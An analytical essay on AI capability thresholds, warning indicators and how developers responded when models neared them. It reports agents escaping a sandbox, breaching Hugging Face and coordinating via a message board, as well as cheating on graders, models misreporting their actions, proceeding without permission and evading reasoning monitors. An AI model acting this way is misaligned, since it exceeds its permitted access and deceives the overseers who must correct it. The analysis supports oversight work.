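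An outsider can't tell whether it was, because the card gives the model's scores but not the score that triggers the alert. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) took the alert as a sign that companies were approaching their own limits. It recommended thresholds with adequate margins of safety, and called for independent bodies to help set them and warn when models come close.

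Almost a year later, new models were still above the alert threshold without having reached the CCL. Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reported better cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro had, but put both models between the two thresholds, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas. This doesn't show that the alert was a mistake, because Google had described reaching the CCL in the "next few months" as a possibility, not a forecast. But once a model has crossed the alert threshold, the threshold can't be used to measure how much closer each later model gets to the CCL.

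In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's evaluations, the speaker says evaluations should trigger "some amount of time" before capabilities become critical. The speaker adds that the existing tests fall well short of the point where radical action would be justified, and that developers need more tests set at the threshold itself.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lets the company test more often or move an alert threshold if faster progress has made the safety buffer too small. The formula implies the same changes when the doubling time gets shorter. Google may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. That is reasonable when the original level was too low, but it also gives a company an easy way to dismiss a warning it doesn't like. Publishing the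 old and new levels with the reason for the change would let outsiders judge which had happened.

Under the 2026 version, Google carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and again for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. It also runs lighter checks after post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. If assessments don't happen on fixed dates, a developer has to calculate its margin from the longest gap it expects between assessments, which may be much longer than the average.

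The framework also adds *Tracked Capability Levels*, which cover significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a CCL. Google applies proportionate safeguards at these levels, so they work as lower thresholds, whereas an alert threshold mainly starts an assessment and a response plan.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of the framework 50 percent for risk tracking because that version monitored only capabilities. If attacks became cheaper or the number of attackers grew, the real margin could shrink even if every model's capability score stayed the same.

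### Yellow lines and red lines

In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), Chinese researchers proposed a "yellow line" to signal that a system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. Models above the line would need stricter checks than the basic testing required below it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built a risk management framework around this idea in 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings of unacceptable outcomes, which it calls red lines. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework calls for stronger protection and more oversight when a model approaches a yellow line, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release.

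Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the lines to 18 models from Chinese and Western developers. None crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Only some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or the one for deception and scheming. But most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out the same for biological and chemical risks.

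A warning that applies to most models no longer helps a developer decide which to examine first. Tests also have to get harder as models improve. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update of the report, added 17 harder scenarios to its test of autonomous cyberattacks.

The yellow and red lines in the laboratory's report mark different levels of severity, but the report doesn't estimate how long models will take to get from one to the other. A developer could estimate this by tracking how fast successive models move through the yellow zone, then compare it with how long its safeguards take to build.

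Models with openly published weights need a larger margin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the yellow and red lines but argues that pre-release testing should start at lower capability levels. A developer can't monitor or withdraw copies people have downloaded, so it has to finish its safety work before release.

### Precursors and leading indicators

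A developer can also watch for the skills that a dangerous capability depends on. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines these as smaller components that a model needs to perform the dangerous action. The paper arranges them on a scale from basic abilities to red lines, and recommends that developers report each one to government AI security institutes as soon as they identify it, before deploying the model.

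If a model has mastered three of RepliBench's four stages of self-replication, its developer knows which one to test next. AISI already calls one of its groups of autonomy tests "precursors", meaning skills that precede hazardous capabilities.

A missing precursor is reassuring only if a model needs it to reach the threshold. A model that can't pass an identity check might not need to if a person opens the account for it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that someone could combine two models with complementary strengths to get past obstacles that would stop either one alone. Precursors also don't show how soon models will reach the threshold, since they might master three skills over two years and the fourth in a month.

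The Frontier Model Forum describes *leading indicators* that developers can monitor while training a model, such as general benchmark scores or the model's error in predicting text. Developers compare these with the pattern from previous generations and test the model more thoroughly if the difference is large. An unexpectedly low score can also be a reason to investigate, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

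Such indicators can reveal a problem months before a test of the finished model would. But the Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict how an improvement on a benchmark will translate into real-world abilities. Leading indicators are therefore more useful for deciding when to test a model than for judging whether it is dangerous.

Developers that are well behind the leaders may not need a full set of dangerous-capability tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for these developers, starts with low-cost evaluations and places a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard thresholds" ahead of the thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

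### Bayesian networks

All of these warnings are based mainly on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers track the estimated risk instead, using a Bayesian network. Each node in this diagram is an uncertain fact, such as the quality of the phishing emails a model can write, and arrows show which facts affect the probabilities of others. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the rest.

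Here is a small example with invented numbers. A company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model writes phishing emails at an expert level. If it does, the chance of a serious loss to phishing this year is 25 percent, and otherwise it is 4 percent. The overall risk is

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 8.2 percent

The company has set a warning level of 10 percent and a threshold of 20 percent. It then runs a test that expert-level models pass 80 percent of the time and other models pass 20 percent of the time. The new model passes, and Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is at expert level to

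(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 50 percent

The risk rises to 14.5 percent, which is past the warning level but below the threshold. If the company then installs email filters that halve the chance of a loss in both cases, the risk falls to about 7 percent. Capability scores would not reflect that improvement, because the model is the same.

A real network would have many more nodes. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would use expert estimates and weight each one as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. As real cases accumulate, they gradually outweigh the initial estimates. For example, an estimate of 20 percent with a weight of ten cases counts as two successes in ten. If the next ten real cases include six successes, the combined estimate is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent.

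Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data on intolerable AI risks exist to validate a network, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase demand. They also note that many networks treat each step as either a success or a failure, and that someone has to keep revising the network because attackers may invent methods it doesn't include.

For now, the method is probably more useful for showing why an estimate changed than for triggering an automatic response. If two experts disagree about whether a company has passed its warning level, they can use the network to find which probability they disagree about.

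### When growth is not smooth

The margin formula assumes that the past rate of growth will continue for the whole lead time. Google makes a weaker assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity", that models won't improve enough between regular tests to cross the whole buffer.

The long-run record partly supports this. METR's 50 percent horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of one doubling every 4.7 months over almost three years. Over a similar period, success on hour-long software tasks in AISI's tests rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent. But two readings can't show whether the change between them was gradual.

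The average also combines a slower period with a faster one. Horizons doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. A developer that used the earlier rate to plan for eight months' notice would have had a little over four months at the later rate, even without a sudden jump in progress.

Individual steps can also be large. Claude Mythos Preview raised the best 80 percent horizon from 70 minutes to about four hours, or about 1.8 doublings. A developer that assumed a four-month doubling time and an eight-month lead time would have allowed for two doublings, so this one model would have used up nearly the whole margin. These estimates are noisy, so the real step may have been smaller.

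A model's success rate on a long task can rise suddenly even when the model improves steadily at each step. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step with 80 percent reliability finishes the whole attack 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent reliability it finishes 35 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, 82 percent of the time. Someone who recorded only completed attacks would see an abrupt change. Giving partial credit for each step, which the Frontier Model Forum says some developers are exploring, would show the improvement sooner.

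This doesn't help when nobody knows which steps matter. Jakub Pachocki observed that OpenAI couldn't predict which abilities would appear as its models got better at predicting text, which is a reason not to rely on any smooth measure alone.

A model's abilities can also increase after its developer has finished testing it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model might fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Gemini 1.5 Pro's cybersecurity results improved significantly after Google first published them. Google thinks this was likely due to better post-training and better software around the model.

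A developer can allow for later improvements in tools by dividing the warning level by a further factor. If it expects them to double a released model's time horizon, the 10-hour level becomes 5 hours. This may be too cautious, because METR's trend already includes some improvement in tools. The allowance makes most sense for open-weight models, since the developer can't withdraw them when better tools appear.

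Mehta proposes adjusting the margin ahead of a threshold to the recent pace of progress, measured over a few weeks to a few quarters, and tightening controls when progress speeds up. A dangerous result on a predefined test can also tighten controls immediately, before the average reflects the change. Google similarly tests both at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability.

A trigger helps only if someone runs the test before the model is in wide use. Developers can also make large jumps in capability less likely. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers who increase capabilities in small, planned steps usually get fewer surprises. A developer could, for example, limit how much computation it adds between tests, though a better training method might still produce a large gain within that limit.

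For deployed systems, the biggest jumps toward a threshold may come from people's decisions rather than progress in AI. A manager can connect an isolated agent to the payment system in an afternoon, and no trend in last month's data would predict it. Mehta's scheme handles a similar case by recalculating a model's risk whenever its reach changes, and it never lets a highly capable model's score fall to zero just because it is isolated. An operator can similarly require a review before anyone widens an agent's permissions.

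## What happened when models neared or crossed thresholds

A threshold changes conduct if a developer that reaches it takes a burdensome step that it would otherwise have skipped or delayed. Since 2025 there have been enough cases to check whether this happens. Nearly all of them involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and most of the information about them comes from the companies themselves.

### Safeguards applied without proof

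Anthropic's 2025 policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Anthropic model before May 2025 ran under ASL-2. The company trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced that Claude Opus 4 would run under ASL-3, although the company had not determined that the model needed it.

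Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" in a passage that a commenter quoted under a critical forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The commenter was confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases. The policy required the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it, so the step was less voluntary than "precautionary" suggests.

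According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's latest model when it began work on the ASL-3 safeguards, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them. Anthropic started then because later models were increasingly likely to need them, and the safeguards were in place when Claude Opus 4 was released.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says OpenAI treated the launch as High for biological and chemical risk, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with that rating. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI had outlined the safeguards a month earlier, in June.

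The test results don't fully explain the rating. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. Perhaps OpenAI thought that an agent with tools could do more harm with the same knowledge, or had become more cautious about borderline results. OpenAI may also have given the rating when it did because its safeguards were ready. That would be a worse sign, because the company's preparations would then determine when the threshold applied.

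The post adds that OpenAI was relying on its safeguards for the first time. The company had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the early rating as a practice other developers could copy.

Both companies added protections before release, as their frameworks required, but neither cancelled a product. These cases are fairly good evidence that thresholds affect when companies add safeguards, but they don't show what a company does when a threshold requires it to stop.

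### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Critical level applies to development as well as release. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

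On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

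These examples involve only a few targets, but one of the two definitions of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or gave the higher rating despite some doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, 27 days after the company first said it couldn't rule out Critical.

| What the 2025 framework said | What OpenAI did |
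|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls within a day of its first conclusion |
| At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that didn't meet the new controls and continued the rest |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, then rated Astra under the 2025 definitions |
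| Deploy only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Released Astra, but limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first |

OpenAI can argue that it followed the text. The duty to halt begins when a model reaches Critical, and by the time OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient. But this reading allows a company to avoid a halt by delaying the formal rating until its safeguards are ready. Astra was probably almost as capable on 7 August as on 1 September. During those 25 days, OpenAI carried out something like a partial halt.

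It is also hard to check whether the safeguards met a "Critical standard". In its September post, OpenAI says they must prevent malicious users from carrying out certain attacks and must quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself, but it gives no pass mark for either requirement. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters would have to catch the attempts that Astra did not refuse, about one in 12.

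The precautions had drawbacks for both OpenAI and its users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

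The Critical threshold was at most part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI said it slowed down because Astra might be rated Critical and because of the July attack on Hugging Face, and its September post linked the two-week pause to the attack. The threshold's clearest direct effect was an extra monitoring rule that OpenAI introduced on 7 August for all use of Astra with tools.

By November, releasing a model rated Critical was no longer unusual. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that had helped researchers find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and initially limited access to selected partners and security teams. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 to the public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* says that the new models have capabilities comparable to those OpenAI had restricted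 to vetted teams two weeks earlier, and that banks must now assume attackers have those capabilities too.

That warning may be too strong, because an unvetted user still has to get past the model's safeguards. But it shows how much depends on those safeguards. Eleven weeks after the first Critical rating, a rating at that level determined which protections a model came with more than whether the public could use it.

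### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

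| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on Artifactory, a server for installing software |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the same server |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents using the message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server; a security alert follows, but staff decide the evaluation can continue |
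| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, and they regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, stop test runs, and disclose its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

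No autonomy threshold gave a warning, because OpenAI's framework treated long-range autonomy only as a research subject. The cyber threshold had given some warning, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated Sol High for cybersecurity. The framework also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level.

But the agents were in an evaluation, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. The company's monitoring focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The research model fell into another gap, because OpenAI's framework schedules most tests before deployment and covers a model still in development only if the company's forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk.

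The useful warnings came from the agents' behaviour. The first unauthorised internet connection occurred on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, and a later review found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training. A rule to stop the run after any unauthorised internet connection until someone had investigated would have applied to the first one. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

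Such a rule would also stop some harmless runs, but OpenAI has since adopted a version of it. When its monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a complete threshold on conduct, and like Anthropic's ASL rule, it requires developers to act when in doubt.

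OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the replayed activity was probably easier to detect than a new incident would be.

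Outsiders have examined only part of the record. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings staff missed in May and June.

### Whether "autonomy" describes it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue". According to Common Dreams, she thought people were confusing faulty reward functions with autonomy, in a system doing a task it had been given access to do. Peter Wildeford, by contrast, stressed that nobody had used the AI to do harm and that "the AI itself was the attacker". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

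OpenAI's later findings support Khlaaf on the cause. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

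Her point about access is weaker. OpenAI had switched off internet access for many of these environments, and agents with separate tasks were meant to be isolated. In its reasoning, one agent called using a leaked Hugging Face credential "arguably unauthorized", then continued to weigh the risk against the goal of solving the task.

The breach fits Engin and Hand's definition of autonomy because no person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. The definition doesn't require a wish to escape or do harm, and nothing OpenAI has described shows one. A faulty reward explains why the agents kept going, but how far they got depended on their ability to act alone. A threshold would have to measure that ability, which correcting the reward doesn't remove.

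The agents also influenced each other. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says the agents became much more capable by pooling their work than any one of them was alone. This resembles the individual-to-collective threshold that Engin and Hand describe, and a test of a single agent could have missed it.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

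In September, an AI agent in training used an error in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

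In June, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after agents gained control of an internal server. Three months later, a query to a chatbot led to a pause across several models. The company had suffered a serious breach in between, and authorities were investigating it. That seems to have made the company more cautious about the next incident, since no capability threshold explains the difference.

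OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause and that it hoped to train later models from the same base.

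The decision was costly, and the framework's capability thresholds didn't require it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misreports its work is both a poor product and a safety problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release to meet its safety standards.

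The release of GPT-6.2 about seven weeks later shows why an explicit threshold would help. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. These problems may have been milder than those of GPT-6.1. But OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no level of deception at which the company must withhold a model, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

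Other signs suggest that the breach changed how OpenAI works. OpenAI says that researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September, and grew faster after the company began responding to the incident. It has also started to prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to begin, though it calls the full version an aspiration. The guidelines Mowshowitz summarises require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes.

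### Thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports the latest crossing. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's "first externally released" model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol and the GPT-5.6 models did not meet the threshold.

The immediate consequences were small. The High threshold requires stronger security, and OpenAI says it also strengthened its internal safeguards against unauthorised behaviour by the models. Mowshowitz credits the company for acknowledging the crossing but doesn't expect the measures to be enough when they matter most. The Critical threshold would require far more, and OpenAI's October success rates on research tasks suggest that its agents had not yet reached the level of a "superhuman research-scientist".

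METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic came close to the upper threshold in the company's 2025 policy, but Anthropic had replaced that policy in February, months before the estimate.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

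The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may fall behind rivals that continue, with little benefit to the public. This is reasonable for a single company, but the change makes the pledge weakest when competition is closest, because a condition like this would never require any developer to pause if none had a significant lead. Each company would also judge its own lead, and its estimate may be inaccurate because competitors keep their strongest models private.

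Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, but OpenAI paused training twice in the next seven months. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was ahead at the time of the second pause, and he urged it to respond by holding back its own next large models. OpenAI's pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, or before anything had gone wrong.

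Published risk reports can partly replace a promise to pause, because outsiders can check them, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. But a reader who learns that a risk is growing still cannot make the company act.

### Enforcement from outside

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach and five days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. OpenAI presents its pauses as its own decisions, and nothing in its accounts suggests that the Commission used its powers to cause them.

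American states have used their existing powers to respond to the harm. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and officials in other states asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reports. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved the company's guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

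The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk its reputation if the auditor found out and could tell the public.

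OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site within the company. The arrangement includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If the assessors can choose which months to examine, they could learn things that a review limited to one week in July could not reveal.

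## Acting before harm or waiting for evidence

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after a security alert, and its agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. If the staff had stopped the run, OpenAI would have lost some test results, and nobody would have known that it had prevented an attack. Anyone who acts on a warning has this problem, because people can see what was lost by acting but usually not what harm was prevented.

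### The break-even probability

A simple inequality helps to compare the two. Acting early pays when

p × H × (e − l) > D

Here *p* is the probability of the harm if nobody acts and *H* is its size in dollars. Early action would avert a share *e* of the harm. Late action, which starts only once damage has begun, would avert a share *l*. *D* is the cost of the delay that early action causes.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That warning is one starting point for estimating H, the size of the harm. Suppose H is $200 billion, the delay from acting early costs $1 billion, early action averts 50 percent of the harm, and late action averts 30 percent. Early action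 then saves an extra $40 billion if the harm occurs, so it pays when p, the probability of the harm, is above 1/40, or 2.5 percent.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Late action averts nothing | 1% |
| Late action averts 45% | 10% |
| The harm is $20 billion | 25% |
| The delay costs $10 billion | 25% |
| Early action averts only 31% | 50% |

Two people can agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about whether to act now. If both think it is 5 percent, the one who expects late action to avert 30 percent of the damage should act now, and the one who expects it to avert 45 percent should wait. Much of the argument about AI policy is about *l*, the share of damage that late action would avert, which depends on how quickly institutions respond. OpenAI could add new monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. Legislatures take longer,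 and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

The probability p also depends on how reliable the warning is. If harmless models often trigger an indicator, p is low after any one alarm, and the developer incurs D each time it acts on a false alarm.

### What the inequality leaves out

A dollar value for H works for damage that people can repair or insure against, but not for the deaths of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of control over AI, after which nobody could apply what they had learned. Setting H to infinity doesn't help, because then any probability above zero would justify any precaution, however expensive.

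D is also easy to underestimate. If a delay holds back medical research, D includes the deaths that occur in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. But delaying one new model by six weeks doesn't delay medicine by six weeks, since researchers can keep using existing models.

The case for acting early also depends on what competitors do. If the company that pauses accounts for 40 percent of the risk and its competitors carry on, acting early averts only 8 percentage points more of the harm than acting late, instead of 20, and the break-even probability rises from 2.5 to 6.25 percent. It rises further if the company's customers move to a less careful competitor. The same pause can therefore make sense for a whole industry but not for one company.

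Finally, the inequality treats the decision as a single choice made on today's information, although a developer that waits may learn something.

### Precaution, and the value of being able to undo a mistake

David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know what is wrong with it, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the terms used above, p becomes clearer as time passes, but l falls.

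Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. An emergency dispatch centre that adopts an AI system could keep enough trained staff to run a shift without it. This would cost money every year, but the centre could then switch the system off if it proved unsafe. The dilemma is also less severe for a model that runs on its developer's own servers than for one with openly published weights.

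The *precautionary principle* is a more direct argument for acting early. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version permits early action without specifying how likely the damage must be. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its promoters have shown it is safe.

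The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent because precautions create risks of their own. A long approval process for drugs protects patients from side effects but leaves others untreated, so the principle would forbid both the drug and the delay. Similarly, GPT-6 Cyber could help an attacker, but the flaws it helped to find in Firefox would have stayed open longer if OpenAI had withheld the model from everyone.

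Sunstein does defend a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities, he argues, it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case, as long as the precaution isn't too burdensome. But people can imagine a catastrophe for nearly any technology. Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires partly solve this problem by requiring a plausible path from a capability to very large damage before a developer commits to anything.

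Economists have a related argument about irreversible choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when developing a natural area would destroy it for good, preserving it has an extra value, because the owner may learn more and can still develop it later. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in a similar position. Suppose publication would bring $3 billion in benefits, with a 5 percent chance that criminals use the model to do $50 billion of damage. Publishing now is worth

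3 − 0.05 × 50 = $0.5 billion

so a simple calculation favours it. But suppose the developer could run a three-month test that reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, at the cost of a tenth of the benefits. It would publish only if the model passed, and waiting would be worth

0.95 × 2.7 = about $2.6 billion

The extra $2.1 billion comes entirely from what the test reveals. If the test revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only $0.2 billion, and the developer should publish at once. A delay is therefore easier to justify when the developer can say what it expects to learn.

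People who want to postpone regulation can also appeal to option value, since a legislature may learn something by waiting and a new agency is hard to abolish. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so it supports a two-week wait that expires by itself more strongly than a licensing system with its own staff and budget.

### How much evidence to demand

Rules based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared for a risk that emerges quickly. The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition mentioned two approaches that might ease it: an early warning system that triggers safeguards when new evidence appears, and a requirement that developers show a model is safe before releasing it.

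Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that policy should rest on evidence, but they object to setting the standard of proof so high that no rule can meet it. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed because some harms are much easier to document than others and because AI companies control much of the research. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

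They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document models, report incidents and give outside researchers access. These rules have a small D in the inequality and improve estimates of p. This seems to be the strongest part of their argument. The historical part is weaker because tobacco and fossil fuels are cases where the early warnings were right. A fair comparison would also include warnings that proved wrong.

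Access alone may not settle much. METR had it at Anthropic, but other researchers still can't check its estimate of the company's pace.

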